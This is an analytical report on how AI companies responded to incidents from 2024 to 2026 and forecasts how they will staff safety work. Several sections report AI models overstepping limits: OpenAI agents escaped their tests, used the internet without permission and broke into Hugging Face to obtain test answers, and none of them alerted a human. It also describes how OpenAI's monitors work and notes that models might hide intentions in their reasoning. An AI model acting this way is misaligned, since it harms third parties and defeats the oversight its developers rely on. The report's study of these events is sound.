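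## How AI companies responded to incidents, 2024–2026

The first serious public failures at AI companies involved ordinary users rather than the catastrophes their founders had feared. Parents blamed chatbots for their children's deaths, and people used an image tool to undress strangers in photographs. A failure closer to those fears came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. The companies changed their products and procedures quickly, but there is much less evidence that they hired more safety staff.

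### Teenagers and chatbots

Character.AI ran a service where people talked with chatbots that played invented characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with one of the chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company on 22 October 2024, and the lawsuit drew national attention to his death.

Within about a day, Character.AI announced new protections, including changes to what its models would say to minors and a reminder after an hour of use. It had recently added a message that directed people to a suicide-prevention line when they typed certain phrases. The company said it had hired a head of trust and safety and a head of content policy during the previous six months. Those hires came after Setzer's death but before the lawsuit, so by date they count as anticipatory investment, unless managers already knew about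 the death and were reacting to it.

Character.AI took its strongest measure much later, 13 months after Garcia sued. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would stop users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters from 25 November. Other families had sued in the meantime, and the day before the announcement two US senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Expected regulation may therefore have influenced the timing more than the first lawsuit did.

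In a similar case, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI acknowledged the same day that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It released parental controls on 29 September, 34 days after the lawsuit. Parents could link to a teenager's account, limit the hours of use and receive a warning if OpenAI detected signs of acute distress. The teenager had to accept the link, so the controls did little for teenagers who kept their accounts secret. In January 2026 OpenAI began using software to estimate which users were under 18 so it could apply stricter rules to them.

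OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people. Spending ten minutes a week on each of them would have required about 5,000 full-time reviewers, a third as many as Facebook had in late 2018. OpenAI relied mainly on retraining its model, with advice from more than 170 clinicians, and reported that the new version gave 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory responses.

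The clearest sign of recruitment came in December 2025, four months after the lawsuit, when Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was offering $555,000 a year, plus shares, for a head of preparedness. The job would include reducing cybersecurity risks and harm to users' mental health. But OpenAI was at least partly filling a gap, because it had moved its first head of preparedness to other work in July 2024 and his successor had since left the role.

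### Sexualised images from Grok

People can publicly use Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI lab xAI, on X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to edit photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or almost naked. Some of the pictures were of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

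On 2 January 2026 news organisations widely reported that people were using Grok to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothes. A week later X limited Grok's image tool on its site to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 14 January X announced that it would stop Grok from making such edits for all users, including subscribers. Reuters reporters who tested Grok afterwards found that it still sometimes made these images.

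xAI had some warning, because journalists had shown in August 2025 that its video tool would make nude videos of celebrities. CNN reported that three members of its small safety team had left in the weeks before the scandal. Five months later the Future of Life Institute's reviewers could still find no meaningful safety team there, so xAI seems to have answered the scandal by restricting the product without building much safety capacity.

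| Company and exposure date | Response | Date | Time after exposure |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Character.AI, 22 October 2024 | New limits and warnings for minors | October 2024 | About a day |
| | End of open-ended chats for under-18s | 25 November 2025 | 13 months |
| OpenAI, 26 August 2025 | Parental controls | 29 September 2025 | 34 days |
| | Advertisement for a head of preparedness | 27 December 2025 | 4 months |
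| | Software to estimate users' ages | January 2026 | 5 months |
| xAI, 2 January 2026 | Image tool on X limited to subscribers | 9 January 2026 | 7 days |
| | Block on editing real people into revealing clothes | 14 January 2026 | 12 days |

Like Pinterest's block on vaccine searches, most of these responses are product changes that do not require a large new team. The measures most likely to drive customers away tended to come later. Character.AI added warnings for minors immediately but took more than a year to stop their open-ended chats. xAI's first restriction may have led some users to subscribe.

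### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, the models escaped the test system, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for answers to the test. They obtained some private data and also got into part of OpenAI's own research network.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role on 21 July. Hugging Face had reported the attack five days earlier without knowing who was behind it.

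| Date | What happened | Distance from OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Staff see early signs | Late May: an OpenAI team notices AI agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission | 8 weeks before |
| Harm occurs | 11 July: the agents get into Hugging Face's systems | 10 days before |
| Public knows OpenAI's role | 21 July: OpenAI says its models were responsible | – |
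| Company commits resources | 21 July: OpenAI imposes stricter controls on its research systems | Same day |
| Capacity works | 28 August: OpenAI restarts a large training run after putting new requirements in place | 38 days after |

OpenAI missed several chances to act before the attack. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it did not know what another team had seen in May. They repaired the system and let the tests resume.

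An unnamed OpenAI employee told Booth (*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026) that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. Managers at Facebook and Uber had also heard about problems from their own staff before the public did. At OpenAI, the warnings failed partly because they did not reach people who understood their significance, which hiring more researchers would not necessarily have fixed.

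OpenAI could also have learned from Anthropic, which disclosed in April that Mythos, a model it was using internally, had gained unauthorised access. Anthropic discovered this when the model emailed a researcher. Three months after that disclosure, OpenAI was still running hacking tests without its best monitoring.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's existing monitors covered many large training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests that led to the break-in, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

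OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not monitored the model because it underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The employee who spoke to Booth attributed the lack of monitoring to OpenAI's testing system, which did not have it by default. The two accounts are compatible, since someone would have had to consider the model dangerous enough to monitor it as an exception.

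OpenAI had deliberately switched off some protections to find out how well the models could hack, because a model that refuses to attack anything cannot show its full ability. Monitors can run without changing the test's difficulty, so OpenAI could have left them on and measured the same abilities, using some extra computing power.

| Measure | Announced | Days after 21 July | Most likely trigger |
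|---|---|---:|---|
| Stricter controls on research systems | 21 July | 0 | The break-in |
| Monitoring whenever Astra, an unreleased model, uses tools | 7 August | 17 | Astra's cyber rating |
| Monitoring of training and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | 18 August | 28 | Both |
| A two-week pause in some training | 18 August | 28 | Mainly the break-in |
| Clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop a run | 26 August | 36 | The break-in |

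OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the expanded monitoring works. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. If they find something suspicious, they pass it to more powerful AI systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions for signs of theft, sabotage or unauthorised access. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system raising a concern. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are instructed to pause the work.

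The second half-hour shifts the burden of proof to the staff on call. In June they could let a suspicious test continue because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rules they need evidence that the activity is harmless. This change in authority could prevent harm without adding anyone to the safety team.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. Constantin called this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it. If a lab has 100 units of computing power and uses 30 of them for monitored work, the monitors would need about six more units, or 6% of the total.

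Even so, the arrangement may last longer than OpenAI's broken promise of computing power to Superalignment, because each monitored run adds to the cost, which rises as the company grows. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI's spending on computing grows about threefold a year. If the share of monitored work stayed the same, spending on monitoring would triple too, without a new decision each year. OpenAI could still save money by narrowing the rule, and outsiders would find this hard to detect.

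OpenAI's two-week pause covered training of the newest models it meant to release. It was the first time the company had paused any part of development because of safety concerns, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer, along with many research tasks that did not yet meet the new security rules. It kept working on customer products and smaller experiments, so the pause was narrower than Microsoft's 2002 halt in Windows development.

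OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, 38 days after disclosing the incident. It could act faster than Microsoft in 2002 or Facebook in 2017 because it had already invested in the monitoring software, people who understood it and chips to run it on, although this investment had not prevented the break-in.

### The part played by Astra

OpenAI told reporters on 18 August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made them more urgent, Forlini reported. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports a weaker statement that the measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in.

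OpenAI's other explanation was Astra, a forthcoming model that had taken no part in the attack. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from its tests that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework, which covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced monitoring for all of Astra's work as an agent and paused any internal use that did not meet its stricter security rules.

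The dates support OpenAI's account of this measure. The Astra rule came 17 days after the disclosure of the break-in, but only about a day after the cyber rating. OpenAI had also committed in its framework to pausing development at the Critical level, so it would have had to act on Astra even without the attack on Hugging Face.

That account fits the other measures less well. On 21 July, more than two weeks before Astra's rating, OpenAI tightened its research systems and promised to improve monitoring during internal tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, states that the two-week training pause came after the break-in and was meant to strengthen the training systems. On 26 August, OpenAI described its new safeguards as a response to the incident and, separately, to Astra's abilities.

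The Astra rule is also hard to classify. It came just after OpenAI had a very similar public failure, which would make it incident-driven investment. But an internal test determined its timing, as one had when Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview. The break-in probably made OpenAI more willing to act on the result, because a company that had just lost control of one model would find it hard to ignore a warning about a stronger one.

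Outside pressure is a less convincing explanation for the early measures. Booth reported that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the break-in, because California and New York require AI companies to report only safety incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in late August, after most of the measures were in place. California did not sue until 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times.

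Employees applied pressure sooner. On 28 July more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international tools for slowing automated AI development. Forlini noticed that OpenAI also used the word "pacing" to describe its pause. The letter may have influenced the pause itself or only how OpenAI presented it.

### Would the new safeguards have stopped the attack?

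OpenAI ran its current monitoring system on records of the incident and concluded that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI had already used what it learned from the investigation to improve the system's ability to spot the kinds of behaviour involved, so the system may do less well against a different kind of attack.

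The system also relies heavily on reading a model's reasoning. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have found that a model's written reasoning does not always reveal the real reasons for its behavior. Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions in their reasoning. The detectors that monitor internal activity provide a second source of warning, but OpenAI has not published enough to show how often they would catch a model whose reasoning looked harmless.

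Changes to the models themselves may matter more. OpenAI built a simulated version of its hardest hacking tasks, with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual protections removed, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI had trained Astra to stay within its permissions, so the result suggests that the training worked on this kind of temptation. The result is little evidence of how Astra would behave in situations that neither its training nor the test included.

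Outside researchers checked only part of OpenAI's account. Fortune (2026) reported that the company asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety groups, to investigate the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack on Hugging Face but not the warnings in May and June, when staff could have prevented it. The public therefore relies mostly on OpenAI's own account of its management failures.

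### The Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. In August, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July, within weeks of the break-in, and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team the next day and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

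Both sides describe separate leaders for separate dangers, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team. Nobody appears to have lost a job. An undated OpenAI job advertisement, *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, describes the Preparedness team in the present tense, but the company may have written it before the change.

The difference could matter even if the headcount stayed the same. A specialist in biological risks may know that area better than a general team. But a model can be dangerous because it combines abilities, such as planning an attack and hiding the evidence, so someone has to consider them together. The new structure could work well if Jain has the time and authority to do that. If each specialist looks only at one danger, OpenAI could repeat the failure of May and June, when one group's warning meant little to another.

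OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining ahead of a public share sale. The change also followed July's wider merger of safety and research teams. The timing alone does not show that the break-in caused the change, since OpenAI could have planned the reorganisation for months and completed it in late July by coincidence.

### The October departures

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety organisation around the start of October. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on its investigation of the break-in, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager.

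OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. It later described a pattern of misconduct without giving details, and did not link the dismissals to the break-in or to their dealings with METR. Their accounts appear in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak said OpenAI told him, though never in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He added, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruitment work and had not removed it when she asked.

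In a joint letter on 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns about whether the company could monitor Astra and denied wrongdoing in their contact with METR. They warned that their dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access. They urged the company to preserve its ability to monitor its most advanced models closely.

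Outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were fair without the evidence behind them. Safety researchers can break confidentiality rules like anyone else, and OpenAI has a legitimate reason to enforce those rules, especially while attorneys general are investigating. But the company also needs staff to report problems to managers and speak openly with auditors it has invited. If employees believe that doing so could get them fired, OpenAI may lose some of the warnings that its new alert rules depend on.

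David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. The four departures would barely change an estimate of about 200 safety staff, but those who left had unusual knowledge of how OpenAI investigated its failures and explained them to outsiders.

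### Did OpenAI hire more safety staff?

OpenAI said it had redirected staff to security, safety and alignment after the break-in. It did not say how many people moved, for how long or what they had been doing before. Reassignments like this one and Microsoft's in 2002 do not show up in job advertisements, and they can end without an announcement when people return to their old work.

The best source on hiring is Epoch AI's daily archive of OpenAI's and Anthropic's job advertisements, updated on 25 November 2026. Epoch's published breakdown, by Denain and Hutcheson, dates from March, four months before the break-in, and has no separate category for safety. It is therefore uncertain whether either company advertised more safety jobs after July.

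Answering the question would require sorting the advertisements by their descriptions and comparing the months before and after 21 July. This is feasible, since *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter article written before the break-in, used an AI agent to analyse openings at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI over a holiday. Interpreting the result would be harder. If a lab had 40 safety openings among 700 before an incident and 60 among 900 afterwards, safety openings would have risen by half, but their share would have risen only from 5.7% to 6.7%, so most of the increase would reflect the company's growth.

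Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic would help to separate the effect of OpenAI's incident from industry-wide trends, but Anthropic was already recruiting. On 15 July, the day before Hugging Face reported the attack, Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) described Anthropic's search for specialists in catastrophic harms to test its models and strengthen their defences before release, with salaries in the middle to upper $200,000s. Anyone who counted Anthropic's safety openings only after 21 July could mistake this earlier recruitment for a response to OpenAI's incident.

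Some of OpenAI's new job openings were for people who would explain its safety work. Marketing Brew found several such advertisements in August, including one for a "strategic narrative and impact lead" who would help senior leaders and the public understand what the company's safety efforts had achieved. OpenAI has since withdrawn that advertisement. In their study of data breaches, Bana and colleagues would have counted these jobs as symbolic. That label is a little harsh, because another listing was for someone who would explain the remaining uncertainties as well as the safeguards, but none of these employees could have stopped the models in July.

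### Other labs

OpenAI's disclosure seems to have prompted other companies to examine their own tests, or at least to talk about them. Before the end of July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its agents had reached the internet and hacked other organisations. Meta later reported that its models had broken into real systems during testing. The labs may have found these cases by going back through old records, in which case OpenAI's failure helped them discover problems they had missed. Or they may have already known about the cases and found them easier to admit after OpenAI's announcement.

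Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not initially pause in response to the risk. In mid-August it insisted that its safety measures were good enough to continue without slowing down, according to Axios' *AI+* (2026). Both companies were preparing to go public, so each had a reason to convince investors that its approach was sound. OpenAI could describe its pause as responsible, while Anthropic could argue that it didn't need one because it was better prepared.

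Less than a month later, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI called for AI development to slow down, and OpenAI planned to delay its share sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (12 September 2026). A slowdown would give safety teams more time to test each model, even if the teams did not grow. Anthropic's framework already made any pause depend on competitors, which may explain how it could reject a pause of its own in August and support a wider slowdown in September.

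## What the record predicts for AI lab safety staffing

OpenAI had new monitoring in place when it restarted a large training run 38 days after disclosing the Hugging Face break-in, but there is little sign that it had hired many more safety specialists by then. The earlier cases suggest that this order is normal, with companies changing rules or redirecting equipment within weeks of an incident and hiring people with rare skills much later.

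This forecast applies to a lab that has a serious public failure, survives it and can afford to respond. It assumes that no new law changes the lab's obligations in the meantime.

### Where the time goes

Ramp time has four stages: decision, recruitment, training, and integration. In the decision stage, managers turn a public promise into approved jobs or allocated chips. Recruitment lasts until the new people start work, training until they know the tools and rules, and integration until their work changes what the company does. For automated monitoring, recruitment means obtaining chips, training means adjusting and testing the detectors, and integration means connecting the detectors to each project.

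The ranges below are rough estimates drawn from the cases, in weeks.

| Stage | Contract reviewers | Security engineers | Alignment researchers | Automated monitoring |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Decision | 2–4 | 2–4 | 4–12 | 1–4 |
| Recruitment | 4–8 | 12–26 | 16–40 | 0–2 |
| Training | 2–4 | 4–12 | 8–26 | 2–4 |
| Integration | 2–4 | 12–26 | 26–52 | 2–8 |
| Total | 10–20 | 30–68 | 54–130 | 5–18 |

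Companies can add contract reviewers quickly, as Facebook found, because outside firms can recruit them and their training is short. The estimate for security engineers allows for a slow start to hiring, because Bana and colleagues found that companies were slow to advertise these jobs after a data breach. Integrating staff can be slow even when a company doesn't need to recruit them. Microsoft reassigned its own engineers in 2002 and still took 15 months to release a major product.

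Alignment researchers take longest at every stage, from recruitment to getting their results used. A lab can lose months before it advertises a role. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI's preparedness work had no permanent head for part of 2025 before the company advertised the position in December. Once hired, a researcher has to choose a question, run experiments and persuade the people training the next model to use the results.

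The monitoring estimate is for a lab that already has the software, as OpenAI did. A lab without it would first need engineers to write it, so its ramp time would be closer to the estimate for security engineers.

### The supply of specialists

McAleese counted about 620 technical AI safety researchers worldwide in 2025 and estimated that their number was growing by 21% a year. At that rate, the time to double is:

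ln 2 / ln 1.21 ≈ 3.6 years

Facebook promised to double its safety and security staff in 14 months, which is equivalent to growing by 81% a year, and finished early.

The 21% growth rate is for the whole field and adds only about 130 people a year worldwide, though a single lab can grow faster by hiring from other organisations. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each doubled the technical teams in McAleese's count within a year, they would need 85 more people, or about two-thirds of that growth. Any researchers they hired from each other would not add to the total. Hiring from independent groups could also weaken outside checks. McAleese counted 31 people at METR, which investigates such incidents, so a lab that hired ten of them after an incident would take about a third of METR's staff.

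In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs a training programme for safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders, who described many talented juniors and too few senior people to supervise them. Suppose a lab has ten senior researchers who each supervise three juniors, the most they can manage. To double this team of 40, the lab needs ten more senior researchers as well as 30 more juniors. If it hires only juniors, the quality of supervision falls.

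Job advertisements show the same preference for experience. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) examined 69 openings at eight safety organisations in June 2026. Only 6% were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. Just 11 advertisements gave a minimum number of years' experience, with a median of four years. Anthropic's job board had a similar share of early-career openings, though most of its jobs are not in safety. The sample is small, and organisations fill many senior jobs without advertising them.

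Shorter trials could speed up recruitment, but they would not produce more supervisors. Some employers wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many candidates. Several others told MATS Research that its three-month projects were often too short to show whether someone could work independently. Some large organisations had enough supervisors to grow but could not get permission to hire, a problem that an incident might solve quickly.

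### Transfers, pay and AI agents

A lab can avoid much of recruitment by transferring its own employees. MATS Research distinguishes researchers who develop new safety methods from engineers who build those methods into products. Labs fill the engineering jobs largely from within because the work requires knowledge of the company's systems. For example, an engineer might have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding. Transfers therefore help most when a lab already knows what protection it wants to build.

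Higher pay can attract a safety researcher from a competitor within months, but it increases the total supply of researchers more slowly because people from other fields need time to learn the subject.

AI agents could matter more than either. OpenAI estimated that agents completed 23% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in March 2026 and 46% in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so better choices may explain some of the improvement.

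Results also varied by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Watching a training run is similar to safety monitoring, so agents may help with monitoring sooner than with building protections into products.

A success rate of 46% does not nearly double a team's output, because people still have to check the agents' work and redo the failures. Suppose a researcher can delegate half of all tasks, and checking each result takes a quarter of the time the task would have taken. The researcher then needs 89.5% of the original time to do the same work:

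0.5 + 0.5 × (0.25 + 0.54) = 0.895

That raises output by about 12%, as much as seven months of hiring at 21% a year.

| Tasks a researcher can delegate | Agents' success rate | Checking time per task | Gain in output | Equivalent time spent hiring |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 46% | 25% | 12% | 7 months |
| 50% | 80% | 25% | 38% | 20 months |
| 90% | 80% | 10% | 170% | 5.2 years |

Only the 46% comes from OpenAI's data. The share of safety work that researchers can delegate and the time they spend checking it are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on both.

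OpenAI's researchers seem to value agents more highly than the first row implies. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, though nobody actually had to make that trade. If the remaining 60% could do all the team's work, each person's output would be about 67% higher. METR (2026) warns that surveys of this kind are hard to convert into estimates of how much faster research has become. It cites one in which four of 18 respondents thought Claude Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of further work on the surrounding software.

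Agents still need experienced people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. Employers told MATS Research that senior engineers notice an agent's bad designs, while junior engineers often accept them. Automation may therefore increase demand for experienced people, who are already the hardest to find.

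Another difficulty is that the agents doing safety work may share the faults researchers want them to find. During the Hugging Face attack, at most six of OpenAI's agents considered alerting a person and none did, according to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026). More than 1,000 agents had escaped their test environments over several months. A lab that uses such agents as safety researchers needs a way to check them without relying on similar agents.

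In the following example, a lab with 40 specialists wants to do as much safety work as 80 specialists could do without AI agents. Higher pay raises the growth of its specialist staff from 21% to 40% a year. The lab also moves 20 engineers into safety work, where each does half as much as a specialist.

| Assumptions | Time to double the work |
|---|---:|
| 21% annual growth | 3.6 years |
| Transfers | 2.5 years |
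| Higher pay | 2.1 years |
| Transfers and higher pay | 1.4 years |
| Transfers, higher pay and agents that raise output by 12% | 1.1 years |

With all three advantages, the lab takes about 13 months, close to Facebook's 14-month target. But that requires the lab to outbid its competitors, and labs cannot all grow at 40% if the field is growing at 21%.

### Twelve predictions

The predictions below concern the next serious public failure at a lab, and they measure time from the date the failure is exposed. "Specialists" means technical safety researchers, and the lab should count them the same way each time.

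| Time since exposure | Measure | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Computing power | The lab commits more chips to monitoring or containing its models | It makes no such commitment |
| | Job postings | Safety's share of openings rises by less than two percentage points | It rises by two points or more |
| | Specialist headcount | Outside hires add less than 5% | They add 5% or more |
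| | Decision rights | The lab sets a new rule on who must stop suspicious work | It sets no such rule |
| One year | Computing power | The lab still monitors every type of work it named after the incident | It has dropped at least one type |
| | Job postings | Safety openings increase, but their share rises by less than two points | Their number does not increase, or their share rises by two points or more |
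| | Specialist headcount | The lab has more specialists, but fewer than twice as many | The number has not grown, or has at least doubled |
| | Decision rights | Executives can still overrule safety staff about a launch | A safety body has a veto that executives cannot overrule |
| Three years | Computing power | Monitoring uses more chips than it did after one year | It uses the same number or fewer |
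| | Job postings | Safety's share of openings is within one point of its level before the incident | It differs by more than one point |
| | Specialist headcount | The lab has made no single cut of 20% or more to its specialists | It has made such a cut |
| | Decision rights | The lab has weakened at least one of the new rules | Every rule is at least as strong as before |

The prediction about outside hires in the first month is the most likely to be right, at perhaps 95%, because recruiting a specialist usually takes at least four months. The job-posting predictions are based on what happened after data breaches, when firms posted more security jobs but increased their other postings almost as much.

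The three-year headcount prediction deserves only about 60% confidence. Social media companies took roughly five years to make their first large cuts, but that estimate comes from just two companies, and OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team after ten months. OpenAI also hopes to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, a lab might cut specialists because agents can do their work, and headcount would then be a poor measure of safety capacity.

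Cost is one reason to expect weaker rules after three years. OpenAI said in August that its new security standards had already brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The pressure to reduce both will continue after public attention fades. Axios reported the same month that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework. Comparing the new version with later ones will show whether the rules lasted.

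The one-month predictions are partly based on OpenAI's response to the July break-in, so that response is a fair test only of the later predictions, which can be checked on 21 July 2027 and 21 July 2029. Epoch AI's archive of job advertisements should be enough to check the predictions about job postings, but checking the headcount predictions requires numbers that the labs have so far declined to publish.

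### Where the comparison could fail

The companies in the older cases all survived to improve their safety work. A sufficiently large AI disaster might leave nobody able to learn from it, making investment after the incident useless. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Even if that impression is wrong, hiring in response to an incident takes a long time to improve safety. On the estimates above, an alignment researcher whom OpenAI decided to recruit because of the July break-in would become fully useful in August 2027 at the earliest.

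A social network's new reviewers in 2018 worked on much the same product that had caused the scandal. A new safety researcher at an AI lab, however, may arrive after the lab has replaced the model involved. OpenAI had already produced both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra by November 2026.

The faster AI develops, the more each week of ramp time matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, a 54-week wait covers as much progress as about two years did before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and progress on clearly defined tasks may not carry over to all research.

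Competition could slow the response, because a lab that moves chips and engineers to safety work may fall behind, but it may not be the deciding factor. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September with a public warning about AI, told followers that the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American labs to slow down more viable. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules the same month. If the labs do agree to slow down, an incident at one could change safety work at several much faster than ordinary hiring would.

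AI labs also differ from most of the older companies in how many employees wanted safety work before an incident. The record suggests that such employees affect how quickly a company responds more than when it starts responding. Stamos's team at Facebook had already investigated the Russian accounts, and OpenAI had already built its monitoring software, but both companies made their largest public commitments after the incidents became public. Anthropic is the strongest evidence against this pattern because its founders made safety a purpose of the company and it was recruiting specialists before the July break-in. The forecast may therefore underestimate early spending at labs whose leaders share their staff's concerns.

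### Bringing the spending forward

Liability for harm could make a company spend more on safety before an incident, because it would have to pay for other people's losses as well as its own. In the spending model described earlier, a firm that expects a 2% chance of losing $100 million spends about $0.41 million on protection. If it would also have to pay $200 million for harm to others, it spends about $1.45 million. Liability works best for harms a company can afford to pay for, such as injuries to individual users. Damages larger than the company's total value add little incentive, because the company could not pay them. Liability may also discourage staff from writing down near misses, since those records could become evidence in court.

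If risk assessments were mandatory, a lab's own plans would determine when it did safety work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documents should be required before a lab continues any of its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually become full safety cases, but acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those used in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to support independent assessments.

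The specialist shortage need not prevent this. If five labs each did six assessments a year, and each assessment took three specialists a month, the work would require 7.5 full-time people. The greater danger is that labs will write documents that satisfy the rule without changing the training run. Kwon and Johnson's hospital results give reason to worry about this, because extra security spending was associated with a smaller benefit when it was made under legal pressure. An assessor with the power to stop a run would make such documents riskier for the lab.

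Near-miss reporting could let every lab learn from an incident before anyone suffers serious harm. California and New York laws did not require OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in, and independent researchers told NPR that the company had known of other incidents with escaped agents and kept quiet. A lower reporting threshold would have to exclude harmless alerts. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further checks and send about 50 of the most serious to human reviewers, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A regulator could realistically examine summaries of those 50, or about 2,600 a year, but not the other five million or so flagged each year.

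Companies would still decide which alerts count as serious. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place outside evaluators inside the company to verify safety practices and report incidents. They would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, so they could check the alerts that the company chose not to report.

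A fixed share of the budget would protect safety work as a lab grows if it applied to each year's spending, unlike the share OpenAI promised its Superalignment team. A share of computing power is an incomplete measure because, as Anthropic points out, safety research usually needs less computing power than training the most advanced models. A lab could meet a computing target by running more monitors while neglecting the researchers who work out what the monitors should detect.

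A budget rule would also have to cover chips freed when a lab restricts a dangerous model. In the week after OpenAI tightened its rules for Astra in August, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work it analysed. Other models took up about 85% of the freed chips. OpenAI concluded that computing power will "naturally be channeled into alternative uses". The budget rule could reserve part of it for safety experiments, which a lab can begin with its existing staff.
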